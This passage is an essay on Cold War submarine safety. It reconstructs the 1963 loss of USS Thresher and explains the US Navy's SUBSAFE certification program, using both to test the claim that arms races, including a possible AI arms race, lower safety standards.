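# Submarine safety in the Cold War and the argument that arms races lower safety standards

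## Safety under competition and the Cold War submarine race

From the mid-1950s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the American and Soviet navies competed under the sea, and together they built about 400 nuclear-powered submarines. Both navies lost submarines in accidents, and the Soviet navy lost more. In April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American attack submarines, sank with everyone aboard. Later that year the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies that a submarine is watertight and can recover from flooding. American yards completed more nuclear submarines in the 1960s than in any other decade, so the navy tightened its safety rules while it was building fastest.

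This contradicts the common view that military rivals lower their safety margins because each fears falling behind. That process is usually called a race to the bottom on safety.

### The argument and its three versions

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, made the argument about military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), but it fits many technologies. He argues that testing a new system takes time, which a rival may use to field its own system first. A military that worries about this accepts somewhat more risk and shortens its trials. Its rival does the same for the same reason. Both end up with accident-prone equipment, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

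A navy benefits from skipping a month of tests when the expected gain from a month's lead exceeds the expected harm from the extra accidents. Rivalry makes the lead more valuable without making accidents less likely. The argument therefore requires that safety measures take time or money or reduce performance, and that planners weigh an accident less heavily than a lost lead. The second condition is less certain than it seems, because a navy that loses a submarine to flooding also falls behind by losing a crew and a warship.

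Scharre hedges his conclusion with "could" and "may", and he denies that there is an AI arms race, since military spending on AI is far too small to meet the usual definitions. He thinks that believing a race is under way can be enough to make militaries hurry, but he also grants that they have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment. He says militaries do not expect accident-free operations, but in a footnote he makes an exception for the US submarine force, whose very low accident rate he credits to rigorous procedures such as SUBSAFE.

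The US Navy raised its safety standards in the middle of the submarine race, which refutes the claim that racing always lowers safety. Whatever its rival was doing, it also refutes the claim that racing lowers all rivals' standards together, with each matching the other's cuts. It does not refute the claim that racing usually lowers safety, because a tendency allows exceptions. Challenging that claim would require counting many races or showing that the conditions behind this exception are common. Scharre's wording commits him only to a tendency, so the US Navy's example does not refute him.

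Even if American standards rose after 1963, they might have risen further or sooner without a Soviet fleet to keep up with. A counterexample of this kind cannot rule that out, because nobody has observed the US Navy of the 1960s without a rival. The history can directly test the simpler claim that standards fall as a race goes on.

### What each navy wanted and what it built

The competition began with USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine, which the US Navy launched in 1954. Earlier submarines ran on batteries when fully submerged and had to come near the surface regularly to run their diesel engines, which, unlike a reactor, need air. Cote (2003), in *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, reports that in exercises in 1955 Nautilus made simulated attacks on 16 ships, running at 24 knots, and could outrun the homing torpedoes of the day. American officers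 thought it a superb weapon, but also realized how hard defending against submarines would become once the Soviet Union had boats like it. The first Soviet nuclear submarine, of the class that NATO called November, followed in 1958.

The two navies wanted submarines for different purposes. From about 1960 the US Navy used its attack submarines mainly to hunt Soviet ones, at first by planning barriers across the routes from Soviet ports to the open Atlantic, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Other American submarines carried ballistic missiles for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The US Navy hunted Soviet submarines because of an old worry about convoys. In *Why 2,000 or Even 400 Submarines?*, Polmar lists protecting shipping to Europe as one of the US Navy's two principal missions, alongside nuclear strike. He says the Soviet force peaked at 390 submarines of all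 types in 1962.

Soviet planners armed many of their early nuclear submarines with cruise missiles for use against American aircraft carriers, which could launch nuclear strikes on Soviet territory. Ballistic-missile submarines then became the priority. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who led the Soviet navy from 1956, believed they had made attacking targets on land the navy's main mission, according to the American Naval Submarine League. From 1973 the Delta class carried missiles with enough range to reach the United States from Soviet home waters, and much of the rest of the fleet began guarding these submarines there.

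Ward (2024), in *Out of the Blue*, argues that Soviet naval aims were largely defensive throughout, and that British and American analysts misread them by assuming that the Soviet navy would use its ships as their own navies would. If he is right, part of the American fear was misplaced. This would not weaken the case as a test of the race-to-the-bottom argument, because that argument depends on what competitors fear, and even a mistaken fear can lead a navy to shorten a test program.

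Whether "race" is the right word is itself in dispute. Polmar (1981), in *Soviet Nuclear Submarines*, noted that each navy had some 90 nuclear submarines in about 1970, and then denied that a numerical race followed, because American budgets after Vietnam would not allow the US Navy to keep up. His figures for the nuclear boats that each side completed bear him out:

| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
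|---|---|---|
| 1954–1960 | 13 | 3 |
| 1961–1970 | 78 | 77 |
| 1971–1980 | 30 | about 95 |
| In service, early 1981 | 114 | about 170 |

The Soviet column uses Western estimates from the time. Drawing on a Russian shipbuilding history from 1996, the U.S. Naval Institute counts 235 Soviet and 169 American nuclear submarines for the whole Cold War. The American total includes a small research craft. Subtracting Polmar's counts from these totals leaves about 60 Soviet and 47 American boats for 1981 to 1991, so the gap in building rates narrowed again in the Cold War's last decade. With diesel boats included, the totals are 727 Soviet and 212 American submarines.

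The programs also differed in method. After Nautilus, the US Navy built another one-off, then a class of four, then several more single boats, and used them to try out different reactors. Soviet yards went straight into series production of three classes with the same reactor plant. Polmar writes that the Soviets were willing, as they had been in earlier diesel programs, to put advanced designs into production before thoroughly proving them. That is close to the behavior Scharre fears, though it began when the Soviet Union was four years behind, and this evidence does not yet show what harm it did.

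### Who led, and when

Numbers mattered less to submariners than three qualities of the boats themselves, and the lead in these was divided.

Quietness mattered most, because submarines find one another mainly by listening. The United States led in quietness from about 1960 to about 1980, a period that Cote calls the navy's "happy time". It began with the Thresher class, whose designers set the noisy machinery on a flexible mount, or raft, so that less vibration passed through the hull into the water. An assistant secretary of the navy testified in 1965 that there was no magic in the technology, only long attention to every pump and pipe connection, and that the Soviets could be expected to follow. The Soviets took much longer than he and his colleagues feared. As late as 1976, American specialists wrongly expected the new Delta boats to be quiet.

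The US Navy's acoustic advantage declined with the Victor III, which entered service in 1978 and was harder to find than the Navy had estimated, and then with the Akula of the mid-1980s, which roughly matched the older American boats still in service. The newest American boats kept an edge. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, dates the start of the decline somewhat earlier, to the mid-1970s, in *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* By then, the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, had revealed to Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines.

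Quieting, one of the main goals of the competition, bears on safety because it rewarded careful workmanship rather than the haste one would expect from the race-to-the-bottom argument. When USS Gurnard, a boat of the class after Thresher, turned out surprisingly noisy in the 1960s, investigators found many small imperfections in contractors' equipment, which the shipyard had not checked well enough, but no flaw in the design. The remedy was strict and expensive quality control. Its purpose was to reduce noise, not to prevent failures such as leaks, so it should not be counted as a safety program.

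The lead in submarine speed changed hands. USS Skipjack, of 1959, was very fast for its time, but the American boats that followed were slower because they were larger and kept the same reactor. According to Polmar, the Soviet Victor class, which could exceed 30 knots, took the lead in 1967, and no other combat submarine matched it until USS Los Angeles was completed in late 1976. The Soviet Alfa was faster than either, reaching 41 knots, but technical problems delayed it for years and the Soviet navy never had more than a handful.

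Depth is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. The Thresher class went deeper than earlier American boats, and Polmar found no further American advance in the next twenty years. Western analysts believed that Soviet boats went deeper still, and estimated that the Alfa could reach 2,000 to 2,500 feet. The US Navy began new torpedo programs in 1972 partly to hit it at that depth. According to Cote, the true figure was about 1,100 feet, within the range of American boats of the 1960s. The Soviets did lead in depth by the 1980s, when the single boat of the type NATO called Mike became the deepest-diving combat submarine ever built.

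When SUBSAFE began in 1963, the US Navy was ahead in the quality that mattered most and would stay ahead for many years, though it did not know this at the time.

### Why depth is dangerous

A submarine's crew lives inside the pressure hull, a strong steel or titanium shell that holds air at roughly surface pressure. The water pressure outside rises by about one atmosphere for every 10 meters (33 feet) of depth, reaching about 440 pounds per square inch at 1,000 feet. A nuclear submarine also draws in sea water to cool its steam plant, and the pipes, valves and joints that carry this water inside the hull may have to withstand the same pressure.

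If a pipe or fitting that holds back seawater breaks, water enters very fast. Its speed is about √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *h* is the depth. At 300 meters, or about 1,000 feet, that is 77 meters per second. Allowing for losses at the edges, a hole 5 centimeters across would let in around five tonnes a minute. The spray would strike electrical equipment long before the weight of the water became the main worry.

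Test depth is the greatest depth at which the navy allows a submarine to operate in peacetime tests. The hull collapses at a greater depth, and the margin between the two gives the crew room to recover when something goes wrong near test depth. A crew has two main ways of recovering.

One way for a flooding submarine to reach the surface is to drive upward. A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so it neither rises nor sinks strongly, and it changes depth by tilting small wing-like planes as it moves. With enough speed, it can climb even when flooding has made it heavy. The planes only work when water flows over them, so losing propulsion at depth is very serious. A sudden reactor shutdown stops the main engines and leaves only a weak battery-driven motor. If the boat is already heavy, it starts to sink, and the rising pressure squeezes the hull so that it displaces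 less water and makes any leak run faster. Polmar thought that a reactor shutdown near test depth was probably the first in the series of failures that sank Thresher.

The other way to surface is to make the boat lighter. Ballast tanks lie outside the pressure hull, and the crew fills them with water to dive and with air to surface. In an emergency blow, the crew forces high-pressure air from storage bottles into the tanks to expel the water quickly. At 300 meters the surrounding pressure is about 31 times that at the surface, so a given quantity of air clears about one thirty-first of the volume it would clear at the surface. The blow is therefore weakest at depth, where the crew needs it most, and a system that passes its trials in shallow water may fail near test depth.

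Every remedy for these dangers carries a competitive disadvantage. A thicker hull adds weight and reduces speed. A shallower depth limit leaves a submarine less water to hide in, and a submarine in the yard for joint inspections cannot follow a Soviet one. The race-to-the-bottom argument describes this trade-off, yet from 1963 the US Navy repeatedly chose the safer option while facing a large and growing Soviet fleet. Why did the US Navy raise its standards during the race, and what made that possible?

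## The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher had been in commission for eleven months when she returned to Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, her builder, in July 1962 for repairs and changes that the yard expected to take six months. By then her crew had made about 40 dives to test depth, and the Navy had set off 10,000-pound charges as close as 370 feet from her in shock trials. In a letter that November, her captain called her "the best ASW [anti-submarine warfare] submarine afloat today" and wrote that the most dangerous condition aboard was the risk of salt-water flooding at or near test depth. The letter became evidence in the investigation of her loss, documented in the twelve volumes of the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963).

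### The last dive

Thresher left Portsmouth on the morning of 9 April 1963 with 129 people aboard, 112 from the Navy and 17 civilians, mostly shipyard staff. She met her escort, the submarine rescue ship USS Skylark, made a shallow dive, and traveled overnight to water about 8,500 feet deep, some 200 miles off the coast. Skylark never had Thresher on sonar the next day, and the two crews could talk only by underwater telephone, which carries voices through the water.

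At 7:47 a.m. on 10 April, Thresher reported that she was starting a deep dive. The Navy blacked out her test depth in the records it released, but the usual published figure is 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for the previous class. All seemed well until about 9:13, when Skylark received a message to this effect: "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Am attempting to blow." Skylark's captain asked twice whether Thresher was in control. A garbled transmission at 9:16 seemed to contain the words "test depth", and another at 9:17 seemed to contain "nine hundred north". At 9:18, listening stations picked up a burst of low-frequency noise of the kind a collapsing hull makes. Some of Skylark's crew heard what sounded like a ship breaking up, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017).

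Skylark searched and dropped grenades to signal Thresher to surface. Her captain waited until about 10:45 to have a report drafted. It reached shore two hours later and left out Thresher's message about difficulties. The Court of Inquiry criticized him for this but found that it could not have contributed to the loss.

### The Navy's explanation

The Court consisted of five officers under Vice Admiral Bernard Austin, and it took evidence until early June 1963. Its members thought Thresher had "in all probability" sunk through a chain of failures. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was then in charge of the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, gave Congress much the same account in 2003 (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

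According to this account, a pipe joint in the engine room failed and seawater entered through a hole between two and five inches across. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down automatically. Thresher then had only its battery-driven motor, which could drive it at about 5 knots. The crew tried to blow the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the air flow.

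By the Court's figures, a four-inch hole at 700 feet lets in 31.7 tons of water a minute, ignoring losses at the edges. Blowing the tanks removed 12.4 tons a minute and the drain pump another 1.1. At 1,300 feet the inflow would have been over a third greater, and both blowing and pumping would have been less effective. Without her engines, Thresher could not have survived a hole of that size.

Compressed air cools sharply as it expands through a narrow opening, and any moisture in it freezes. To test this effect, the Court ordered a full blow on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa, which was still at the shipyard. Ice blocked and then burst the strainers in the air valves in about thirty seconds. Nobody had discovered the problem earlier because the Navy had tested these systems only for a few seconds in shallow water, according to inquiry testimony reported by the U.S. Naval Institute. The design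 rules required enough air to empty the tanks twice at periscope depth and made no allowance for greater depths. Thresher's system was also vulnerable to electrical failure. If the power went out, three of her four air banks closed automatically, and the crew could not blow the tanks at all for 10 to 50 seconds.

The failed joint was the least certain part of the Court's preferred sequence. The Court listed it first among possible sources of flooding, followed by undiscovered shock damage, a flexible hose, a cracked casting and a minor hull failure. It also warned that conjecture might come to be accepted as fact and so narrow the search for causes. Many later accounts nevertheless present the sequence as fact.

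Sullivan counts 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations from the Court, though the record itself lists 20 recommendations. The Court wanted welded joints in place of the larger brazed ones, valves that the crew could close by remote control, a stronger ballast blow, and closer checks on whether shipyards followed their specifications. It also found that no organization at any level worked solely on submarine safety, and asked the Navy to consider creating one. SUBSAFE followed within the year. A separate Thresher Design Appraisal Board reviewed the ship's design and, according to Sullivan, recommended improvements. The Court thought the basic design was good and blamed no individual for the loss.

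### An inspection that was not to delay the ship

Brazing joins a pipe to a fitting by melting a silver alloy into the narrow gap between them. It is cheaper and faster than welding, and as strong if the alloy fills the gap. But a joint can pass a pressure test even when the alloy has not filled the gap, and such joints had failed at sea. In November 1960 a five-inch joint on USS Barbel broke at about 650 feet. The Court counted six submarines, including Thresher, that had serious joint failures before Thresher's last stay in the yard.

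By 1962 shipyards could use ultrasound to measure the bond inside a silver-brazed joint, and the Navy rejected any joint with less than 40 percent of its area bonded. Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints exposed to full sea pressure. Portsmouth tested 145 that dated from her construction, and 20 of them (13.8 percent) failed to meet the standard. At that rate, 414 of the 3,000 joints would have been substandard, which is the basis for Sullivan's "possibly more than 400."

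That figure is uncertain. Even a random sample of 145 would leave a range of roughly 270 to 610, and this sample was not random, because the team started with uninsulated joints. A substandard joint was also not necessarily about to burst. Another yard had tested 115 joints in Thresher's hydraulic systems before her shock trials and found eight below standard. The Navy replaced two and accepted the other six, which all survived the trials intact. Inspectors had rejected about 22 percent of the joints they tested on USS Skipjack and USS Sculpin, a higher rate than Thresher's, and neither ship sank. The estimate does show that Thresher went to sea with many joints that fell below the Navy's own standard, and that nobody knew which ones they were.

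The yard could have found many of them. At the conference that opened Thresher's repair period, planners put the inspection of old joints on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis, meaning that the yard would test what it could without holding up the ship. In August the Bureau of Ships, the Navy's headquarters for ship design and construction, called the matter urgent and told Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasonic team at work throughout the stay and to test as many joints as possible. By the end of November the team had tested 145 joints, and the yard's quality assurance division asked whether to strip the insulation from the pipes and continue testing. On 4 December the yard decided not to, and the testing of old joints stopped. Thresher's captain received a copy of the decision, but neither the Bureau nor anyone above him in the operational command learned of it or of the rejection rate.

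Thresher then spent four more months in the yard. Her completion date slipped five times, from 18 January to 11 April, as the job grew from an estimated 35,000 man-days to more than 100,000. The yard had cut the inspection short to meet the January date, which it then missed for other reasons.

Schedule pressure was part of the decision. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary, the testimony includes the argument that more testing would delay the ship and her next assignment. But many senior officers, including the admiral commanding the yard, also believed that the joints were sound. The joints had survived 40 deep dives, the shock trials and a pressure test. Anyone who believed they were sound would have seen no risk in skipping the inspection, so it is unclear from the record how much of the decision was due to haste and how much to overconfidence. Disorganization also played a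 part. The same yard had tested far more joints on Skipjack a few months earlier. When the Court asked one of its officers, Captain John Guerry, to explain the difference, he said that on Thresher his people had to record each joint individually and had let the paperwork slow them down.

The Court traced the shortcomings it found partly to "the accelerated pace of the submarine program". In four years the Navy's annual shipbuilding program had grown from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the limit on the Bureau's civilian staff in Washington had fallen from 3,800 to 3,100. The number of engineering officers had dropped by about a fifth. During Thresher's stay, Portsmouth was also building five submarines, converting another and overhauling or repairing five more. The Court warned that Portsmouth could become unsafe just as it was due to start overhauling missile submarines.

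This is close to what the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts, and it happened in the navy that later became the argument's best-known counterexample. But Portsmouth had been spending more on quality. In two years its quality assurance staff had grown from 152 to 243 and the budget had more than doubled. The Court's papers also establish the haste better than its cause. A U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the pressure to beat the Soviet Union in technology contributed to the loss. That is plausible, since the Soviet fleet was a major reason the Navy was building so fast. However, a yard with a late job and too few engineers can cut an inspection short even without a foreign rival.

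### The electrical account

The Navy's network of seabed microphones, known as SOSUS, recorded Thresher's last minutes. Bruce Rule, an acoustic analyst who spent 42 years in naval intelligence and briefed the Court on the recording, came to believe that the Court had the order of events wrong. In a letter published by NavSource, a naval history site, he argues that the electrical supply became unstable at about 9:09 and failed at 9:11. The failure stopped the pumps that circulate cooling water through the reactor, and the reactor shut down. Ice then prevented the crew from blowing the ballast tanks, and Thresher sank to about 2,400 feet before her hull collapsed. In his account, flooding did not come first. The Day's *Experts* reported that Polmar also believes an electrical failure began the sequence.

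The two accounts share much of their evidence and read it differently:

| Time (a.m.) | Sound or message | Court's preferred reconstruction | Rule's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:09 | | Flooding starts; crew orders full speed and steers upward | Electrical supply becomes unstable |
| 9:10–9:11 | Noise like a ballast blow | First blow, cut short by ice or loss of power | Ice defeats the attempts to blow |
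| 9:11 | Reactor pumps leave fast speed | Crew switches pumps to slow; engines run for another minute or more | Pumps stop and reactor shuts down |
| 9:13 | "Minor difficulties" | Ship has climbed to about 750 feet | Ship has no propulsion and is sinking |
| 9:18 | Burst of low-frequency noise | Hull collapses | Hull collapses at about 2,400 feet |

Rule's main argument is that the recording lacks the sound flooding would have made. Water entering at test depth hits the inside of a submarine so hard that the whole structure rings. Rule (2015), in *Acoustic Energy Generated by the Impact of HighVelocity WaterJets on Submarine Structures*, puts the jet's speed at over 2,000 miles per hour. This is about ten times too high, since the pressure at 1,300 feet drives water through a hole at roughly 200 miles per hour. His point still holds, because when the Court had a jet released at test-depth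 pressure in a drydock, its members recorded tremendous force, spray, fog and noise.

The 9:13 message also fits poorly with the Court's preferred reconstruction, which requires a hole slightly over four inches across, open since 9:09. By the Court's own flow rates, at least 100 tons of water would have been in the engine room by the time someone aboard spoke of "minor difficulties". The Court's computer runs suggested that the ship could still have been holding her upward angle at that moment, and Skylark's record gives only the gist of the message, but "minor difficulties" would still be an odd description of a flood of that size.

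A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has forced the Navy to release more than 4,000 pages of documents since 2020, and they support only part of Rule's case. A volunteer team that has studied them, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, also considers major flooding unlikely, partly because Skylark's crew heard air blowing and the hull collapsing but not a flood. The documents confirm that the Court had the acoustic timings and built its reconstruction around them. They also show that its members knew the sound at 9:11 was ambiguous, because they considered both stopped and slowed pumps as explanations. But the chart Rule used to brief the Court is missing. The Navy released another chart, which Rule said in 2021 was not the one he had analyzed, so nobody outside the Navy can check the silence on which his case depends.

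The timings also fit poorly with a purely electrical explanation. If the first noise was a ballast blow, the crew were trying to lighten the ship more than a minute before the pumps stopped, so she may already have been too heavy. The volunteer team explains this by proposing that small leaks and poor trim had made Thresher about 20,000 pounds too heavy at 1,300 feet. A two-inch hole would let in that much water in less than a minute, so smaller leaks could have let it in quietly over a longer period. The ship could have carried the extra weight while her engines ran, then sunk when they stopped. This theory seems to fit the evidence best, though it too rests on inference.

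The Navy has not adopted any of these revisions. In a statement on the release, it says that the Court could not conclusively determine the cause and that no evidence found since has clarified it. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), written by the director of the Navy's history office, describes both the flooding account and the acoustic objection and calls the sequence "still debated".

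### If the electrical failure came first

The joint inspection would no longer explain the 129 deaths, and the most direct link between a hurried schedule and the sinking would be gone. The inspection would still show how Portsmouth treated a safety check that competed with a delivery date.

Attention later shifted to how the Navy ran the reactor. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover headed Naval Reactors, which was responsible for nuclear propulsion and its safety. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he agreed at a meeting in April 1961, hours before Thresher's first sea trials, that she should run her reactor pumps at fast speed on deep dives so she could accelerate quickly if something went wrong. At that speed, the pumps depended on the steam-driven generators. At slow speed, they could have run on the battery, so a generator failure would not have shut down the reactor. Once the reactor did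 shut down, the standard procedure was to cut off steam to the engines. Rickover testified that the reactor held enough leftover heat to drive the ship to the surface. Naval Reactors had written a procedure for using that heat but had not approved it for Thresher.

It would also mean that the Navy had spent much of its effort after 1963 on a danger that had not sunk Thresher. That effort would still have been useful, because the Court found that several earlier accidents, including Barbel's, had nearly sunk their submarines. In every version of the story, the ballast system could not bring Thresher up from her permitted operating depth.

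The volunteer team puts most weight on that depth. The Navy nearly doubled it in a single class, from 700 feet to 1,300, and largely kept the systems of shallower boats, strengthening them for the higher pressure instead of designing new ones for it. On this account, competition with the Soviet Union would have reduced safety more through the demand for performance than through schedule pressure. The Navy commissioned computer studies of how a submarine could recover from an accident at 1,300 feet, but they were finished about three months after Thresher sank. They found that her ballast blow was too slow and her air supply too small.

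## The case that a navy raised its standards while racing

After Thresher sank, the US Navy gave up some of the performance it had been racing for. It immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive until it better understood the loss. On 3 June 1963, 54 days after the sinking and just as the Court of Inquiry was finishing its hearings, it created the SUBSAFE program. That December the Bureau of Ships issued the program's certification criterion, which set out what the Navy had to establish about a submarine before letting it operate without restrictions.

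By Western estimates, the Soviet fleet grew from a handful of nuclear submarines in 1960 to some 90 by about 1970. No treaty obliged the Soviets to slow down while the US Navy inspected the pipes in its own submarines. The Navy still chose, unilaterally, to write permanent rules that a finished submarine had to meet before it could be put to full use. It could have treated Thresher as one shipyard's mistake, replaced the worst joints and carried on. The strongest form of the view is that a competitor can tighten its own rules at the height of a race and go on tightening them for decades.

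This is persuasive only if the rules could really hold a submarine back. Three accounts describe them in detail. One is by Sullivan, who headed the office that sets the program's technical requirements. Another is a chapter in *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, which presents SUBSAFE as an example of success. She thanks an admiral and two others for information about the program. The third is NASA (2002), which studied the program for lessons it could use in human spaceflight, and the Navy checked the text for accuracy. All three are good sources for what the rules require, but they are weaker evidence of how faithfully people followed them, because they depend heavily on people with a stake in the program.

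### Keeping water out and getting back up

The Navy has deliberately kept SUBSAFE's aims narrow. The program seeks "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will stay watertight and that the crew can bring it back up if it floods. The SUBSAFE boundary includes everything those aims depend on: the pressure hull and its supporting structure, the systems that contain or touch seawater, and the systems a crew would need to recover from flooding. The Navy marks the boundary on diagrams for each class of submarine, in volumes called boundary books, and has redrawn it as recovery systems have improved.

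Programs other than SUBSAFE handle fire, weapons and the reactor. If an electrical failure led to Thresher's loss, SUBSAFE would have covered the ballast system that failed to bring the submarine up, but not the reactor shutdown that left it without propulsion.

Leveson thinks the program's narrow scope made it more practical and easier to accept, because the extra rigor applies only to what a submarine needs to get home. This matters to a navy in a race, because applying the same controls to everything aboard would have cost far more and added little to a crew's chance of surviving a flood.

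The program changed the boats as well as the paperwork. Thresher's crew could not shut the valves on her seawater systems from one central place. The Navy responded with levers on a central panel that close such valves remotely. It also called for more high-pressure air compressors so that an emergency blow would work properly.

Accounts differ on who started the program. Leveson writes that Rickover gathered his staff after the loss and ordered them to design a program that would prevent another. Sullivan's history of SUBSAFE does not mention Rickover and traces the formal requirements to the Bureau of Ships letter of December 1963.

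### What counts as proof

The Navy certifies a submarine in four areas: design, material, fabrication and testing. For design, it checks whether the drawings and specifications meet the safety requirements. For material, it checks whether the right metal and parts went into the right places, which means tracking them from the purchase contract through delivery, storage and installation.

Fabrication covers how people do the work. Before a yard welds high-strength steel, for example, it must qualify the welding procedure, and each welder must pass a test in it. The yard must also keep its pressure gauges, torque wrenches and other instruments calibrated. Testing starts with single components, then moves to whole systems and finally to sea trials. Some tests, such as X-rays, leave the part intact, while others destroy a sample to check the quality of the rest.

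In all four areas, certification depends on objective quality evidence, which means factual statements about the work, based on measurements, tests or observations that somebody else can check. Weld records, test forms and workers' signatures all count. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks such evidence, however skilled the worker or good the result.

Most of Thresher's silver-brazed joints were probably sound, and experienced people relied on that. SUBSAFE's rules do not allow that reasoning. Leveson notes that the program does not use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a failure, because such estimates usually cannot be verified.

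The evidence shows that people took the required steps, but it doesn't prove that the part will hold. An inspector can misread an X-ray or sign for a test he never ran. Leveson therefore describes the program as resting on the personal integrity of the people who do the work.

### One pipe joint, from the work order to the deep dive

Suppose a Los Angeles-class attack submarine comes to Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for an overhaul in 2002, the year NASA's team visited, and needs a new welded joint in a pipe that carries seawater to cool its steam plant. The same yard had worked on Thresher forty years earlier.

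The planners first look for the pipe in the boundary book for the class. It holds back the sea, so it lies inside the SUBSAFE boundary. If the joint lay exactly on the edge, the yard would still treat it as inside, under a rule that appears in NAVSEA's *Change Synopsis D4*, a list of amendments to the Navy's maintenance rules. (NAVSEA, the Naval Sea Systems Command, is the successor to the Bureau of Ships.)

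Because the joint is inside the boundary, nobody may cut into the pipe without opening a re-entry control record. The record identifies the job and the standards it must meet, and the person who authorizes the work signs it. The detailed instructions should already exist, because the Navy's planning rules require all instructions for the first sixty days of an overhaul to be written, reviewed and authorized before the submarine arrives.

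The new fitting has its own records. The purchase contract states the SUBSAFE requirements, and Portsmouth's inspectors test the metal on arrival. Before the fitting goes into the ship, workers can check its markings against a Navy database to confirm that the material is certified. A welder qualified in the procedure then makes the joint and signs the weld record. An inspector examines the weld, others pressure-test the pipe, and they sign for the results.

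Reviewers independent of the job then go through the test records and confirm that every certification is in the file before the yard closes the re-entry record. At Portsmouth, the yard's quality assurance office signs last. The submarine is not fully certified until that office signs, even if the pipe itself is sound.

The next decision is about the whole ship, and the joint is a small part of it. The yard and the naval authority that supervises it both formally state that the work complies with the requirements. A certification audit team then examines the ship's records and inspects some of the installed equipment. Leveson says that a typical team has twenty to thirty members, about four-fifths from other SUBSAFE facilities and the rest from headquarters. The team looks at a planned sample, so it may never see this joint.

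The program manager, who is responsible for the overhaul's cost and schedule, uses a checklist to collect the approved documents and presents them to the certifying official. According to Sullivan, the certifying official was the admiral in charge of undersea warfare at NAVSEA for a submarine coming out of overhaul, and the executive in charge of building submarines for a new one. The program manager attests that the ship is fit for sea trials. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must be present and agree. Any of them can stop the process until the others resolve the problem, and the certifying official must discuss any dissent before signing.

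The signature permits only sea trials. Before the trials, the crew does a "fast cruise", rehearsing the ship's operation while it is tied to the pier. *Integrated Fleet Maintenance*, a Navy manual, lists messages that must be sent before the fast cruise. The yard verifies its work to the ship and to the ship's immediate superior command. The supervising authority confirms that the ship's condition is satisfactory. The superior command then reports up the chain that it has audited the re-entry records, the periodic inspections and any departures from specification. The list also covers an escort ship, such as Skylark was for Thresher, and only NAVSEA can approve going without one.

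If the trials go well, the Navy holds a second review to decide whether the submarine may return to unrestricted operations, which means diving to its authorized test depth. Checks on the joint continue after that. The Navy issues cards that list when and how to inspect or test critical equipment and what result is acceptable. The crew does some of these inspections and a shipyard does others. If the inspections lapse, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge unless NAVSEA grants a waiver.

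In 1962 Portsmouth could stop testing Thresher's joints without telling the Bureau. Under SUBSAFE, a yard that stopped early would have a gap in its file, and someone outside the yard would have to accept that gap in writing. The yard could still miss a flaw, but it would find it much harder to put off required work without telling anyone.

### Who can hold the ship

The three people in the room with the certifying official represent three offices that the Navy keeps separate, an arrangement people in the program call the "three-legged stool".

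Program managers run the building or overhaul of submarines and are responsible for cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and program managers can choose only from those designs. The safety and quality assurance office administers SUBSAFE, audits everyone's compliance and can challenge the other two.

Pressure from a rival reaches a navy mostly as a deadline or a performance target that the program manager has to meet. An ambitious officer whose submarine is four months late has a strong incentive to think one more inspection unnecessary. Under the arrangement, someone else makes the decision about the standard, so the officer does not have to be unusually brave or patient. In 1962, by contrast, the yard that had to meet Thresher's completion date also decided how many joints to test.

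Waivers show how this works. Suppose the X-ray of the new joint shows a flaw slightly bigger than the standard allows, and welding it again would delay the ship by two weeks. Only the technical authority can grant a waiver, not the yard or the program manager. After receiving a formal request, an engineer there with a written warrant for that subject works out what could go wrong and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The engineer discusses the decision with the program manager and the safety office but is personally accountable for it. An approved waiver becomes part of the submarine's permanent record. If the engineer refuses, the yard must weld the joint again.

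Sullivan says the Navy treats such departures as exceptions, and NASA's team also found that it granted few. However, by 2002 NAVSEA had formally allowed some yards and local offices, which are closer to the deadlines, to approve departures within set limits. It did this to save time and cope with staff cuts.

The offices were also less separate at the top than the image of a stool suggests. In 2002 one officer, Rear Admiral Phil Davis, headed both the organization that bought new submarines and the directorate that supported those in service. The safety office was part of that directorate, though it had its own reporting line through NAVSEA's commander to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer. An admiral in Davis's position might have pressured the safety office, but he could not have rewritten the requirements because final technical authority lay elsewhere.

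NASA nevertheless judged the program relatively immune to budget pressure, giving as its reason "no certification, no submarine". Leveson similarly claims that when program managers complain that the requirements will delay delivery, the requirements prevail. She adds that this depends on support from the top, and her history of the program includes a case in which that support failed. The program could not stop the Chief of Naval Operations from letting USS Scorpion postpone its SUBSAFE inspections in 1967, a decision she attributes to Cold War pressure to shorten overhauls. The submarine sank the next year, probably from an unrelated cause.

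Rules of this kind also lose their effect if people stop believing in them. The Navy therefore trains its headquarters submarine staff every year with the story of Thresher and plays them a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Its shipyards do not punish honest mistakes, but may discipline a worker who hides one. Leveson describes how skeptical NASA visitors aboard a submarine picked a sailor at random and asked him about SUBSAFE, and he gave a complete and correct account. The story comes from an admiral who was proud of the program, so it is weak evidence about the average sailor, but the admiral did let the visitors choose whom to ask.

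### Rules added as the Soviet fleet grew

The system that Sullivan described to Congress in 2003 did not exist in 1963. The Navy built it in stages, almost all of them during the Cold War:

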